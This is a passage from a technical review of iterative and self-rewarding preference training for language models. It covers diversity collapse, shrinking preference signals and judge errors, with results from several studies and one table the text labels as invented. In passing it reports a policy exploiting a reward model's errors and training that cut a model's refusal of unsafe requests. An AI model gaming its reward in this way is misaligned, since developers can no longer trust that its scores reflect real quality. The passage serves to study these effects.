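Each new model is the maximum-likelihood fit to a finite sample from a mixture of the real data distribution P and the current model Q_t, where α_t is the weight on P. If α_t is zero, sampling error reduces the model's entropy on average, as in the earlier work on model collapse. If α_t shrinks towards zero over time, the pull back towards the real data disappears. Small errors then accumulate over the rounds, and the mean of the model's distribution drifts at random.

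These theorems cover copying without a judge to select among the outputs, so they don't cover preference training. Copying can also reduce entropy much more slowly than selection. Suppose each new model exactly matches the frequencies of A, B and C in a sample of 1,000 responses from the previous one. Over five rounds, sampling error then removes about 0.007 bits of entropy on average, while large-K selection with the fixed reward removes 0.88 bits. Sampling error would remove much more in open-ended writing, where there are far more possible responses than samples.

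Zenil extends the conclusion to preference training in a remark, without a separate proof, arguing that a learned reward model is subject to the same collapse as the generator and that a model will exploit any fixed proxy for quality. Zenil exempts only domains where a formal system, such as a compiler or a game engine, can check the result. But the entropy theorem does not apply to a reward model that developers train on human judgements and then freeze, because that model does not learn from the policy's samples. The policy may still exploit the reward model's errors, but that is a separate problem from the loss of entropy through sampling.

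The share of real data also does not measure information that enters through judgements. In SPPO, for example, α_t is zero if it counts only the responses, but the judge's choices add information about human preferences in every round.

One part of Zenil's argument does apply to a fully closed self-rewarding loop. The data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that a model cannot gain information about the world by processing its own output. Adding a judge does not change this if the judge is the same model and no outside information enters. Huang and colleagues start from the same inequality but are more optimistic, because a model can answer more accurately without learning anything new. This improvement is limited by how often the model's own judgement picks out the correct response from those it can write.

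## What measurements over successive rounds show

In theory, repeated selection concentrates a model's output, and selection by the model's own confidence does so faster. Experiments that measure diversity after each round support the first claim, at least for problems with known answers. The second claim has hardly been tested, because few experiments track diversity while a model judges itself. Ordinary post-training (all training after pretraining) reduces diversity even without a closed loop, so a fall in diversity does not by itself show that self-judging is the cause.

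### Five iterations with known answers

Wu, Li and Liu (2025) carried out an early systematic study, *Progress or Regress?*, first released in July 2024. They trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on four sets of problems: CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge), GSM8K, MATH and MBPP (short Python programs).

The first iteration was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the datasets' own solutions. In each later iteration, the model wrote 50 answers to every training problem, and the researchers marked an answer correct if its final result matched the known one. They compared three ways of training on these answers. Iterative fine-tuning used only the correct answers, iterative DPO used pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and a third method alternated between the two. Five iterations therefore include four rounds of training on the model's own output.

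The table gives Mistral-7B's pass@1 after the first iteration and its best later result under each scheme.

| Task | After first iteration | Iterative fine-tuning | Iterative DPO | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 73.38% | 77.81% | 79.85% | 79.60% |
| GSM8K | 61.79% | 68.92% | 70.96% | 72.78% |
| MATH | 13.88% | 15.38% | 15.26% | 17.58% |
| MBPP | 35.2% | 35.8% | 37.0% | 36.4% |

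Accuracy generally rose, then levelled off or dipped slightly after four or five iterations. The largest reliable gain was for Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, which went from 41.60% to 53.91% with iterative fine-tuning. The gains on MBPP are too small to be strong evidence of improvement. Mistral solved three to nine more of the 500 test problems, and choosing the best iteration by its test score inflates the result.

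The researchers drew 50 answers per test problem from each version of Mistral-7B and analysed correct and incorrect answers separately. They measured syntactic diversity by distinct n-grams, semantic diversity by the similarity of sentence embeddings and, on GSM8K only, logical diversity by the share of distinct equations. All three kinds of diversity fell over the iterations under all three schemes, among both correct and incorrect answers.

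Separating correct from incorrect answers matters because a model that makes fewer mistakes will have less varied output even if it keeps every correct method. But part of the fall in diversity among correct answers may be due to sample size. Distinct n-grams and distinct equations are both ratios of unique items to all items, which tend to fall as a sample grows. As accuracy rose, each problem had more correct answers among its 50, which would lower the ratios even if the model's methods stayed the same. Incorrect answers became fewer, which should have raised their ratios, but those fell too. The embedding measure averages over pairs of answers, so sample size does not affect it in this way.

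Iterative DPO kept slightly more semantic diversity than iterative fine-tuning, perhaps partly because DPO also trains on unsuccessful answers. In reinforcement learning, training only on tokens from responses that scored at or above average caused the most severe loss of entropy, while training only on tokens from those at or below average kept entropy high (*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, 2025).

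The pattern also appeared in a larger model. In an appendix, the 2024 version of *Progress or Regress?* reports five iterations of the alternating scheme on Llama-2-70B with GSM8K. Accuracy peaked at the fourth iteration and then declined, and diversity fell as it had in the 7B model.

Wu, Li and Liu also tested whether training on GSM8K helped with algebra problems from MATH. Accuracy fell under iterative fine-tuning and the alternating scheme. It rose under iterative DPO, but the gap between the easiest and hardest problems widened, which the researchers interpret as progress on simple problems at the expense of complex ones. The gap alone does not show this, because they express it as a share of accuracy on the easiest problems. If accuracy rose from 40% to 50% on the easiest problems and from 4% to 4.5% on the hardest, the gap would still widen from 0.90 to 0.91. The alternating scheme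 lowered accuracy on MATH for the smaller model but raised it for Llama-2-70B.

### What the first model could already solve

Higher accuracy could mean that a model has learned to solve harder problems, or that it more often gives an answer it could already produce. To distinguish these, Wu, Li and Liu collected the test problems that a later version of Mistral-7B solved and the first version did not, when each gave only its most likely answer. The first version solved nearly all of these problems when given up to 64 random attempts at each.

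This suggests that the later rounds mostly taught the model to select correct answers it could already write, which fits the theory of sharpening. The evidence is weak for CommonsenseQA, where each question has five options and random guessing would almost certainly find the right one within 64 attempts. It is stronger for GSM8K and MATH, where lucky guesses are rarer, although faulty reasoning can still lead to a correct final answer.

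The test also does not count problems that the first model could solve in 64 attempts but the later model no longer can, because it starts from problems that the later model gained. Detecting those losses requires giving the later models many attempts as well.

*DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) measures accuracy and diversity over six rounds of DPO on Mistral-7B with GSM8K and MATH. Each round used known answers to label the preference pairs and the previous round's model as the reference. Pass@1 rose by 10 to 12 points on GSM8K and 2 to 4 on MATH, usually peaking between the fourth and sixth rounds. In the standard loop, distinct n-grams and embedding diversity declined from round to round, but pass@50 stayed about the same. The model's answers therefore became more alike without a visible loss in the range of problems it could solve.

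Qin and colleagues also tested a version that chose its training pairs for diversity. It kept the answers from all earlier rounds, removed outliers, and then repeatedly added whichever remaining answer made the selected set most diverse. The table compares each version's best round, with 50 answers per training problem.

| Measure | GSM8K, standard | GSM8K, diverse pairs | MATH, standard | MATH, diverse pairs |
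|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams, correct answers | 0.309 | 0.448 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Embedding diversity, correct answers | 0.106 | 0.152 | 0.228 | 0.273 |
| pass@1 | 71.8% | 72.2% | 18.6% | 19.4% |
| pass@50 | 97.5% | 97.2% | 60.6% | 58.6% |

With diverse pairs, diversity held steady or rose over the six rounds. Both versions trained only on the model's own answers after the initial fine-tuning, so six rounds of such training do not inevitably make a model's answers less diverse. Diversity depends in large part on which correct answers the training reinforces.

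Despite the added diversity, pass@50, the share of problems solved at least once in 50 attempts, was slightly lower with diverse pairs on both datasets. Rewording a solution or reordering its steps raises both diversity scores but does not help the model solve a problem it has no method for.

The known answers are a strong external signal, although both groups describe their loops as working without external signals. The experiments therefore show narrowing when a reliable outside standard repeatedly selects the answers, but they do not test what happens when the model supplies the standard itself. They also show more narrowing than the fixed-reward theory predicts. In that theory, equally rewarded answers keep their relative shares, but in the experiments correct answers grew more alike even though the labels treated them all as equally good.

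### Diversity lost without a closed loop

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much diversity conventional post-training removes. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. At the 7B size, three lines of models start from the same base model:

- The Think models learn from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, then go through DPO and reinforcement learning.
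- The Instruct models go through the same three stages with data from a wider range of sources.
- The RL-Zero models skip the first two stages and go straight to reinforcement learning.

The researchers drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and compared their embeddings. The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line of models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
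|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

Training removed about two-thirds of the base model's diversity without a closed preference loop. Most of the loss came from training on other models' answers. Reinforcement learning is closer to a closed loop because the model learns from responses it has just written, but it changed average diversity by only a few points.

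The results behind that average varied widely between tasks. On GSM8K, the reinforcement learning stage of the Instruct line removed diversity equal to 37% of the base model's, the largest loss at any stage other than supervised fine-tuning. On story writing, the RL-Zero models' output was about as diverse as the base model's, but judges preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. The RL-Zero models were not rewarded for stories, so training would not be expected to change their story writing much. The RL-Zero figure of 93% therefore does not show that a model can improve at every task while staying diverse.

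The figures for supervised fine-tuning also need care, because the Instruct line started this stage from the already fine-tuned Think model rather than the base model. Its diversity therefore rose, from 38% of the base level to 62%. Broader data seems to have restored some of the diversity that narrower data had removed, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the rise came from the data and how much from retraining a narrowed model.

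Karouzos and colleagues also measured how much of the loss of diversity remained when they counted only correct responses. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions about format, 83% of the loss remained. On MBPP, only 38% remained, so most of the lost variety came from incorrect programs. A fall in overall diversity can therefore come mostly from losing good responses or mostly from losing errors, depending on the task.

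The result also depends on the type of measure. On a set of story prompts, semantic diversity fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the final Think model, while a length-adjusted measure of distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The stories became more similar in meaning as their wording became more varied, so someone tracking only n-grams would have concluded that post-training had made them much more diverse.

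Other studies have found narrowing without self-judging. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) lists several in which RLHF substantially reduced diversity despite its KL penalty. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes a case in which training a model to follow a fixed output format raised its GSM8K score but reduced diversity. Experiments on closed loops therefore need a comparison with open ones.

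### A model as its own teacher

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) comes closer to such a comparison by testing two ways of learning from the same kind of sample. In both, the model writes several responses to a question, and an outside check determines which are correct.

The first method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a form of reinforcement learning. It makes responses more likely if they score above their group's average, so all the correct responses in a group get the same credit. In the second method, self-distillation, a copy of the model acts as a teacher. The teacher receives one of the correct responses as an example, and training moves the model's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's.

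The teacher gives more credit to responses that resemble its example, and common responses are more likely to become examples. If β is the weight on a KL penalty towards the starting model π₀, the ideal result is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( E[ log( π₀(y|x, y_c) / π₀(y|x) ) ] / (1 + β) )

Here y_c is the correct example given to the teacher, and the average is over possible examples. The log-ratio measures how much more likely y becomes when the teacher is given the example.

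Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, and the model writes one by algebra 40% of the time, one by geometry 10% of the time, and is otherwise wrong. Four in five examples will use algebra. Suppose also that each example doubles the probability of the solution it matches and halves that of the other. The examples favour algebra on average, so with β = 0 the ideal result raises the odds of algebra over geometry from 4:1 to about 9:1. With a reward that depends only on correctness, the ideal result of reinforcement learning would keep the odds at 4:1.

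The formula assumes a fixed teacher. In the experiments, the teacher's weights were a moving average of the model's, so the examples and the teacher could both shift towards the common solution during training.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained two models on four sets of multiple-choice science questions, with three runs for each setting. The table shows averages over the four sets.

| Model and method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
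|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Self-distillation did better than GRPO with one attempt and worse with 16. But random guessing among four options would give the right answer at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time. GRPO's advantage with 16 attempts may therefore partly reflect uncertainty about the answer rather than a greater range of valid reasoning.

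A second task avoids this problem. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, a graph and asked for a path from the centre to a target. Several routes were correct, and each passed through a different category of words, such as birds or fruits, so the researchers could count the routes a model used by counting categories. During training, some routes were shorter and easier than others. Self-distilled models were accurate on similar graphs but used the fewest routes. When the researchers removed a link from the routes to one of the two targets, these models failed almost completely. Models trained with GRPO also used relatively few routes until the researchers added a reward for diversity.

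The self-distillation experiment shows how a model's own probabilities can favour common correct responses even when no incorrect response passes the outside check. Self-distillation differs from self-rewarding because that check still decides which responses can serve as examples. The trained model still used few routes when the teacher saw varied correct examples from other models instead of the model's own output. This suggests that the model's own scoring is a cause of the narrowing, although the two methods also differ in how they apply their updates.

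Entropy was a misleading indicator in these results. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher average token entropy than the GRPO models but lower pass@16.

### The comparison that would isolate the cause

Studies that track entropy, distinct responses or pass@k across rounds of self-rewarding or Nash self-play are hard to find. The original self-rewarding experiment did not measure diversity, and those with self-consistency preference optimisation and SPPO gave only indirect signs that diversity fell. None of these experiments repeated the loop with a different judge to test whether the judge affects how much diversity falls.

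Stranges and Yang (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *What Is Missing*, while testing a new way to rate responses. A judge writes a critique describing what a response lacks, and the rating is the similarity between the embeddings of the response and the critique. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an online version of DPO, which generates and judges new pairs continuously instead of in separate rounds. The table gives the change in the model's mean entropy and its win rate against the starting model.

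| Source of preferences | Change in entropy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −61.27 | 49.9% |
| Scores from 1 to 10 by a language model | −45.3 | 50.1% |
| Critiques by the model as it changes | −53.08 | 51.3% |
| Critiques by a frozen copy of the model | −106.94 | 52.0% |

Entropy fell most when the judge was a frozen copy of the model, although theory suggests that a changing judge can speed up narrowing. It fell less with random preferences, and less still with numerical scores or the changing self-judge. Random preferences might reduce entropy through sampling error, as repeated copying does.

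These numbers are too uncertain to establish the cause. Stranges and Yang give no error bars for entropy, and changes in response length could affect it. The differences in win rate were not statistically significant, so the training may have had little effect on quality under any judge. None of the four settings clearly used an outside judge. A fall in entropy under self-judging means little without a comparison with random preferences.

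A better experiment would vary only the source of the preferences. Every run would start from the same model and use the same prompts, number of responses, training method and number of rounds. The diversity losses in this table are invented to show how to read the results.

| Source of preferences | Loss of diversity | What the difference from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 8% | No row above; the loss comes from training on the model's own samples |
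| Frozen outside judge | 25% | Selection by a consistent standard |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | 30% | The starting model's particular preferences |
| The model itself, updated every round | 42% | Changes in the judge during training |

With these results, the changing judge would account for 12 points of the 42-point loss, and most of the rest would have occurred even with an outside judge. If the last two rows were equal, updating the judge would have had no measurable effect on diversity.

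Several other differences could distort the comparison. A judge that gives many tied scores produces fewer training pairs, so each run should use the same number of pairs. The outside judge should agree with people about as often as the self-judge does, because a more accurate judge might remove more errors. Both judges should also favor longer responses to the same degree. Each run would also need to be repeated, since a difference of a few points could be chance.

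Researchers could test whether the rounds themselves matter with another run, generating all the preference pairs from the starting model and training for the same total number of steps. If diversity fell as much as in the loop, the amount of training would explain the loss better than the repeated generation and judging. Ideally, they would also compare models at equal quality, since a model can stay diverse simply by learning less.

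### One right answer and many good ones

Concentration does little harm when a question has one right answer, such as the sum of two numbers, and the model concentrates on it. Diversity helps here mainly when the model's most likely answer is wrong. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 models at every stage solved 94% to 97% of GSM8K problems within 16 attempts. The base model was right on its first attempt 56% of the time and the final Think model 93% of the time, so on these problems post-training made the model far more reliable with almost no loss of coverage.

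Collapse can do more harm when there are several ways to reach the answer. In the graph experiment, the easy route was enough until the researchers blocked it. A model that has kept only one method may do well on familiar problems but fail on a variation that needs another.

Variety can be part of what people want from open-ended requests. Suppose a model can write 20 equally good stories in response to a prompt, each with a probability of 5%. Ten requests will produce about eight different stories on average. If training raises the probability of one story to 81% and lowers the others to 1% each, ten requests will produce fewer than three on average. Average quality and the win rate will not change, because the stories are equally good, but 81% of the people who use the prompt will get the same one.

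*Diverse Preference Optimization* makes a similar criticism of standard evaluations. Accuracy, pass@N (another name for pass@k) and win rate measure how often responses are correct or preferred, so none directly measures the loss of equally good alternatives. On the story prompts that Karouzos and colleagues used, for example, the final Think and Instruct models beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, but the estimated number of distinct kinds of story in 16 responses fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

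A narrower model may also present fewer points of view on contested topics. The final Think model lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity on PRISM, a set of prompts on which people's values differ. It lost 79% on TruthfulQA, which Karouzos and colleagues group with PRISM when they discuss plural values. But TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so much of the variety lost there may have been false answers.

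*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) shows concentration across many prompts that a reader of one poem might not notice. In the study, 16 open instruction-tuned models wrote more than 1.1 million poems in 15 forms on 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. One family, Ministral 3, began 16.8% of its poems with "in twilight's hush".

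The models could still write in other ways. Each used between 9,817 and 20,077 different pairs of rhyming words, counting only rhymes at most two lines apart. But the most common 1% of pairs made up between 31% and 50% of all uses, compared with 12% in a collection of published human poems. Some of this difference may come from the size of the collections, since the human one has only 1,442 poems and each model's has roughly 70,000. A larger collection contains more rare pairs, so its top 1% includes more pairs and tends to cover a larger share of uses.

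Matthews and Hamilton did not test base models or compare successive rounds of training, so their results do not show what caused the repetition. *No Model Required* (2026) reports that, in a 2024 study, Guo and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned models on generated text and found that creative tasks were the most vulnerable to loss of diversity. They trained the models to copy outputs, without using a judge. The studies that measured diversity over rounds of preference training used mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, where a narrower range of outputs does the least harm and known answers can guide the selection.

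## Whether the preference signal runs out

In a self-rewarding loop, the same model writes both responses in each preference pair, so as it improves, its worst answers get better along with its best ones. If its answers also become more alike, the judge may be ranking responses that hardly differ. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* argues that training then collapses because the DPO gradient vanishes. The evidence that the pairs converge is stronger than the evidence that training collapses.

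### Why near-identical responses give a small update

For a single pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

∇L = −β · w · [ ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ], where w = 1 − σ(r̂)

Here r̂ is β times the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss. At the start of a round, r̂ is zero and w is 0.5 for every pair, however similar the responses are. Any loss of signal at that point must come from the bracketed difference.

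In a linear softmax model, the difference in brackets is the difference between the two responses' features. The example below uses two features, detail and friendliness, and invented numbers, with β = 0.1 and w = 0.5.

| Pair | Chosen | Rejected | Difference | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly different | (0.90, 0.50) | (0.20, 0.40) | (0.70, 0.10) | 0.035 |
| Nearly identical | (0.90, 0.50) | (0.88, 0.51) | (0.02, −0.01) | 0.001 |

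The second update is about 32 times smaller than the first. It also makes the model slightly less friendly, only because the rejected response happened to be 0.01 friendlier than the chosen one.

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* extends this reasoning to real language models with a theorem. The size of the difference in brackets is at most C · ‖h_w − h_l‖, where h_w and h_l are the model's internal representations of the two responses. If the representations converge while C stays bounded, the gradient goes to zero.

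C can differ for every pair, so the theorem does not show that it stays bounded. The proof also treats responses as points in a continuous space, but real responses are strings of separate tokens. "The answer is 12" and "The answer is 15" may have similar representations, yet DPO can still push the last token strongly from one number towards the other.

### A ninefold smaller gap

Temporal Self-Rewarding fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 instruction examples and 1,871 judging examples, then ran four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. The model wrote seven responses to each prompt and scored them with the five-point prompt. GPT-4o-mini independently scored the chosen and rejected responses. The gap between their scores shrank ninefold over the four rounds, while their final-layer representations became more similar.

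The pairs clearly changed, but the smaller gap has more than one possible cause. Scores stop at five, so the gap must shrink once even the weaker responses score well. The model also chose the pairs itself, so if it became worse at telling good answers from bad ones, the gap in GPT-4o-mini's scores would shrink even if the seven responses varied as much as before. The rise in similarity suggests this is not the whole explanation. Reporting the range of GPT-4o-mini's scores across all seven responses would have helped separate the two causes.

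Independent replications are hard to find. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) cite the result in *DRIFT* to motivate their own method but do not repeat the measurement. Prasad and colleagues saw something similar with self-consistency training, where they had to draw extra samples to find rejected solutions as agreement among solutions grew.

### Rejected responses from the past, chosen ones from the future

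Temporal Self-Rewarding widens the gap from both sides. Each round works as follows:

1. The current model and the initial fine-tuned model each write seven responses to every prompt, and the current model scores all 14.
2. The current model's best response becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring of the 14 becomes the rejected one, which in later rounds will often come from the initial model.
3. The researchers train a copy of the current model on these pairs with DPO. This temporary "future" model writes seven more responses, which the current model scores.
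4. If the future model's best response scores higher than the chosen one, it replaces it. The rejected response stays the same.
5. The researchers discard the future model and train the current model on the upgraded pairs.

Suppose the current model's seven responses have scores ranging from 3 to 4. Ordinary self-rewarding would use a pair with a gap of 1. If the rejected response instead comes from the initial model and scores 1, the gap grows to 3. If the chosen response also comes from the future model and scores 5, the gap grows to 4.

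Each round of the full method trains a model twice, so the researchers compared two of its rounds with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. They also tested a version that used past responses but no future model. The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates as judged by GPT-4o, with the length-controlled rate first and the raw rate second. The starting model scored 8.73% and 5.96%.

| Version | 1 DPO training | 2 | 3 | 4 |
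|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 13.29 / 10.99 | 17.00 / 15.71 | 17.54 / 17.08 | 19.92 / 19.69 |
| Past responses only | 14.35 / 11.61 | 20.96 / 19.69 | 24.75 / 27.20 | 25.73 / 29.06 |
| Past responses and future model | – | 20.48 / 19.07 | – | 27.94 / 29.44 |

Past responses account for nearly all of the improvement in the raw win rate, raising it from 19.69% to 29.06%. Adding the future model raises it to 29.44%, a difference of about three of the 805 prompts, although the length-controlled rate rises by 2.2 points. Past responses made little difference in the first round, when the current and initial models were the same. Their advantage grew in the next two rounds, as the shrinking-gap theory predicts.

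However, a larger gap also makes the labels more reliable. The current model's best answer is very likely better than the initial model's worst one, even if the judge is inconsistent. The improvement could therefore come from fewer labelling errors rather than larger gradients, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

### Slower gains, but no breakdown

Ordinary self-rewarding kept raising its length-controlled win rate while its signal shrank, with gains of 4.6, 3.7, 0.5 and 2.4 points over the four rounds. Scores on two other chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, peaked in the third round and fell slightly in the fourth. Overall, the gains slowed, but four rounds are too few to tell whether they would have stopped.

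The pattern also varied between models. With Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary self-rewarding reached a length-controlled win rate of 19.82% in its first round and only 21.53% in its fourth, while the temporal method reached 34.01%. Llama-3.1-70B fits the claim poorly because its raw win rate under ordinary self-rewarding rose in every round, from 22.92% to 32.91%, and the temporal method ended less than a percentage point higher. Neither method helped Llama-3.2-3B much, and its length-controlled win rate stayed below 5%.

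The researchers also replaced the self-judge with Auto-J, a separate judge model, in two sizes. If self-judging had caused the slowdown, an outside judge should have removed it. With the 13-billion-parameter judge, ordinary self-rewarding reached a higher raw win rate, 28.94%, but its length-controlled win rate peaked at 21.43% in the third round and fell to 19.59% in the fourth. Pairs can still converge with an outside judge because the current model writes both responses.

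*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* concludes that the temporal method is better whichever judge is used. The raw win rates support this, but the length-controlled rates are less clear. With the larger Auto-J as judge, the temporal method's raw rate rose from 31.30% to 35.40% in its second round, while its length-controlled rate fell from 26.61% to 19.87%, about the same as ordinary self-rewarding. Longer answers probably explain much of the rise in the raw rate.

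### Other ways to keep pairs apart

SPIN already takes its chosen responses from a dataset instead of the model, but in the same experiments, four rounds of it raised the length-controlled win rate only from 8.73% to 8.93%, with a low of 4.97% in between. A variant that used the model's lowest-scoring response as the rejected one ended at 9.82%. The initial model had already trained on answers from the same pool, so imitating more of them may have added little.

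SPIN's signal should also fade as the model comes to match its data. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, argue that when the two responses are identical, the loss is the same for every policy, which makes training unstable. Their method, T-SPIN, adds a third response from the initial model. The loss rewards the policy for preferring the dataset's response to the model's recent one, and the recent one to the initial model's. The second comparison can still provide a signal after the first has faded. T-SPIN also does not use a reference model.

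The researchers trained Zephyr-7B on 50,000 examples for five rounds and averaged its scores on ten benchmarks:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN without the initial model's responses | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |
| T-SPIN | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

Including the initial model's responses added 1.7 points by the end, and nearly half of that gain came from one benchmark, IFEval. T-SPIN's largest gain came in the second round, when SPIN's signal should still have been fairly strong, so the extra comparison may help for reasons other than replacing a signal that has run out.

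DRIFT takes its rejected responses from real conversations in which users showed dissatisfaction. In each round, the current model writes a new chosen response, usually after seeing the user's complaint. Wang and colleagues ran five rounds on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. SPIN and a form of iterative DPO peaked in the first round and then declined, while DRIFT improved until the fourth round and declined slightly in the fifth.

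The comparison is weak evidence that a useful preference signal ran out, because the competing methods hardly worked to begin with. On WildBench, a test built from difficult user requests, the untrained model scored 48.66. Iterative DPO using all the available conversations had already lowered this to 46.31 after one round, and the score was 46.17 after two.

DRIFT is unusual among these methods because its researchers also checked diversity. They drew 128 responses per prompt from each of three trained models, mapped them by meaning, and measured how much of the high-reward area each model covered. DRIFT covered the most, but the comparison left out the original model, so it does not show whether DRIFT's output was as varied as the original's.

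Wang and colleagues also prove that the average size of the gradients from individual pairs in DRIFT cannot shrink to zero. The proof assumes that a fixed share of pairs keep a substantial weight and that their chosen and rejected gradients keep differing, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The bound also doesn't cover the gradients' combined effect, so pairs with random labels could satisfy it even if their gradients cancelled out.

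### Similar pairs can still move a model

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that near-identical pairs can do damage, contrary to what the vanishing-gradient argument suggests. They trained small models on a single prompt with one-word responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to forms of "Yes".

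A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model represents each word by two numbers, for agreement and emphasis: "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−1, 2) and "Yes" is (1, 0). Subtracting the rejected word, "Never", from the preferred word, "No", gives (0, −1). Their agreement values are equal and cancel, so the update only makes the model less emphatic. One unit of this update lowers the score of "No" by 1 and of "Never" by 2, and leaves the score of "Yes" unchanged. If the three words began with equal probability, "No" falls to 24% and "Never" to 9%, while "Yes" rises to 67%. The DPO loss still improves, because "No" has become more likely relative to "Never".

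The effect extends beyond single words. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They prevented this drop by removing the pairs whose responses had the most similar representations, according to a measure derived from their theory. *SLIME* (2026) instead changes the loss, adding one term that keeps the chosen response likely and another that limits how far the probabilities of the rejected response's tokens can fall.

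DPO can also miss a change that affects both responses equally. *ECHO* (2026) traces some text-generation failures to a shift in the model's final hidden state that chosen and rejected responses share. The shift nearly cancels when DPO compares them, so the loss barely penalises it, and one token can eventually replace the words the model would otherwise use. The model still ranks held-out pairs well while this happens. The experiments did not use closed loops, but they show that output can collapse while the preference loss looks normal.

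Even if the gradient does shrink, the training steps may not. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a DPO run on well-formed responses that differed only in their judge scores. The gradient norm stayed near 50 and was clipped to 1, so the gradient could have shrunk about fiftyfold before the clipped gradient became any smaller. Adam, a widely used optimiser, also compensates for smaller gradients by dividing each update by the typical size of recent ones. It matters more whether the useful part of the gradient shrinks relative to the noise.

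### Whether ties act as a brake

If a loop stops learning once its responses are equally good, it might also stop narrowing. In the fixed-reward theory, a distribution stops changing when every remaining response has the same reward. Whether this happens in practice depends on how the judge labels near-ties.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use a formula for DPO's ideal result that makes the dependence explicit:

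π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) · ( γ / (1 − γ) )^(1/β)

Here γ is the probability that the judge prefers y₁. If γ is 50%, training leaves the odds between the two responses unchanged. If γ is 55% and β is 0.1, the odds shift toward y₁ by a factor of 7.4. A slight but consistent preference, such as one for longer answers, can therefore keep concentrating the distribution even when the responses no longer differ in quality.

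To test the effect of ties in translation, the researchers drew 32 translations of each sentence from a model, then paired the best with the worst and the two closest in quality with each other. Adding the close pairs to the training data kept the model nearer to the reference model but made its translations worse. This is the best direct evidence that near-ties can limit how far a model drifts from the reference model, though it comes from a single round of training with an outside measure of quality.

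The brake on collapse is probably weaker in a self-rewarding loop, because the model usually sees only one labelled pair per prompt. If the two responses are equally good, the label still favours one of them. An opposite label can cancel this only if it comes from another prompt and its effect carries over. Training can therefore still remove good alternatives by chance.

Labelling errors can also make a model much worse, rather than only stalling its improvement. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to give safe answers and flipped some of the correct labels, meaning those on which the model's judgement agreed with GPT-5's. With no flips, three rounds of training raised the quality of its answers from 89.9% to 92.2%. Flipping 5% of the correct labels reduced the gain to 0.3 points, and flipping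 15% caused a loss of 13.3 points.

Most of that loss came from the loop. After the same first update, quality fell by a further 12.8 points when the model kept judging itself, but by only 0.1 when the judge was frozen. However, the flipped labels included clear cases, and swapping the labels on a safe and an unsafe answer does more harm than swapping them on two nearly equal answers. The experiment shows how a loop amplifies errors, but the errors from near-ties might be milder.

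One option is to let the judge declare a tie. Chen, Yang and colleagues modified DPO so that training on a tied pair brings its two log-ratios closer together, and found that adding ties no longer made translations worse. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each pair's label is right, reversed or a tie, and weakens the update when the preference looks weak. Such methods still let training slow when preferences are weak, whereas Temporal Self-Rewarding is designed to prevent that slowdown by supplying clear contrasts in every round. Its researchers did not measure the diversity of the trained model's answers, so the extra learning may have reduced that diversity faster.

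## Whether the model's judgements and tasks stay sound

Clear contrasts between responses help only if the judge usually ranks the better one higher. In a self-rewarding loop, every update to the policy also changes the judge, so an error in one round's preferences can affect the next round's judgements. Some loops also let the model write its own problems, which may drift towards ones it learns nothing from. Most proposed safeguards are meant to make the judge more consistent, but consistent judgements can still be wrong. Some long runs have ended with a model giving the same wrong answer to every question.

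### How one bias spreads
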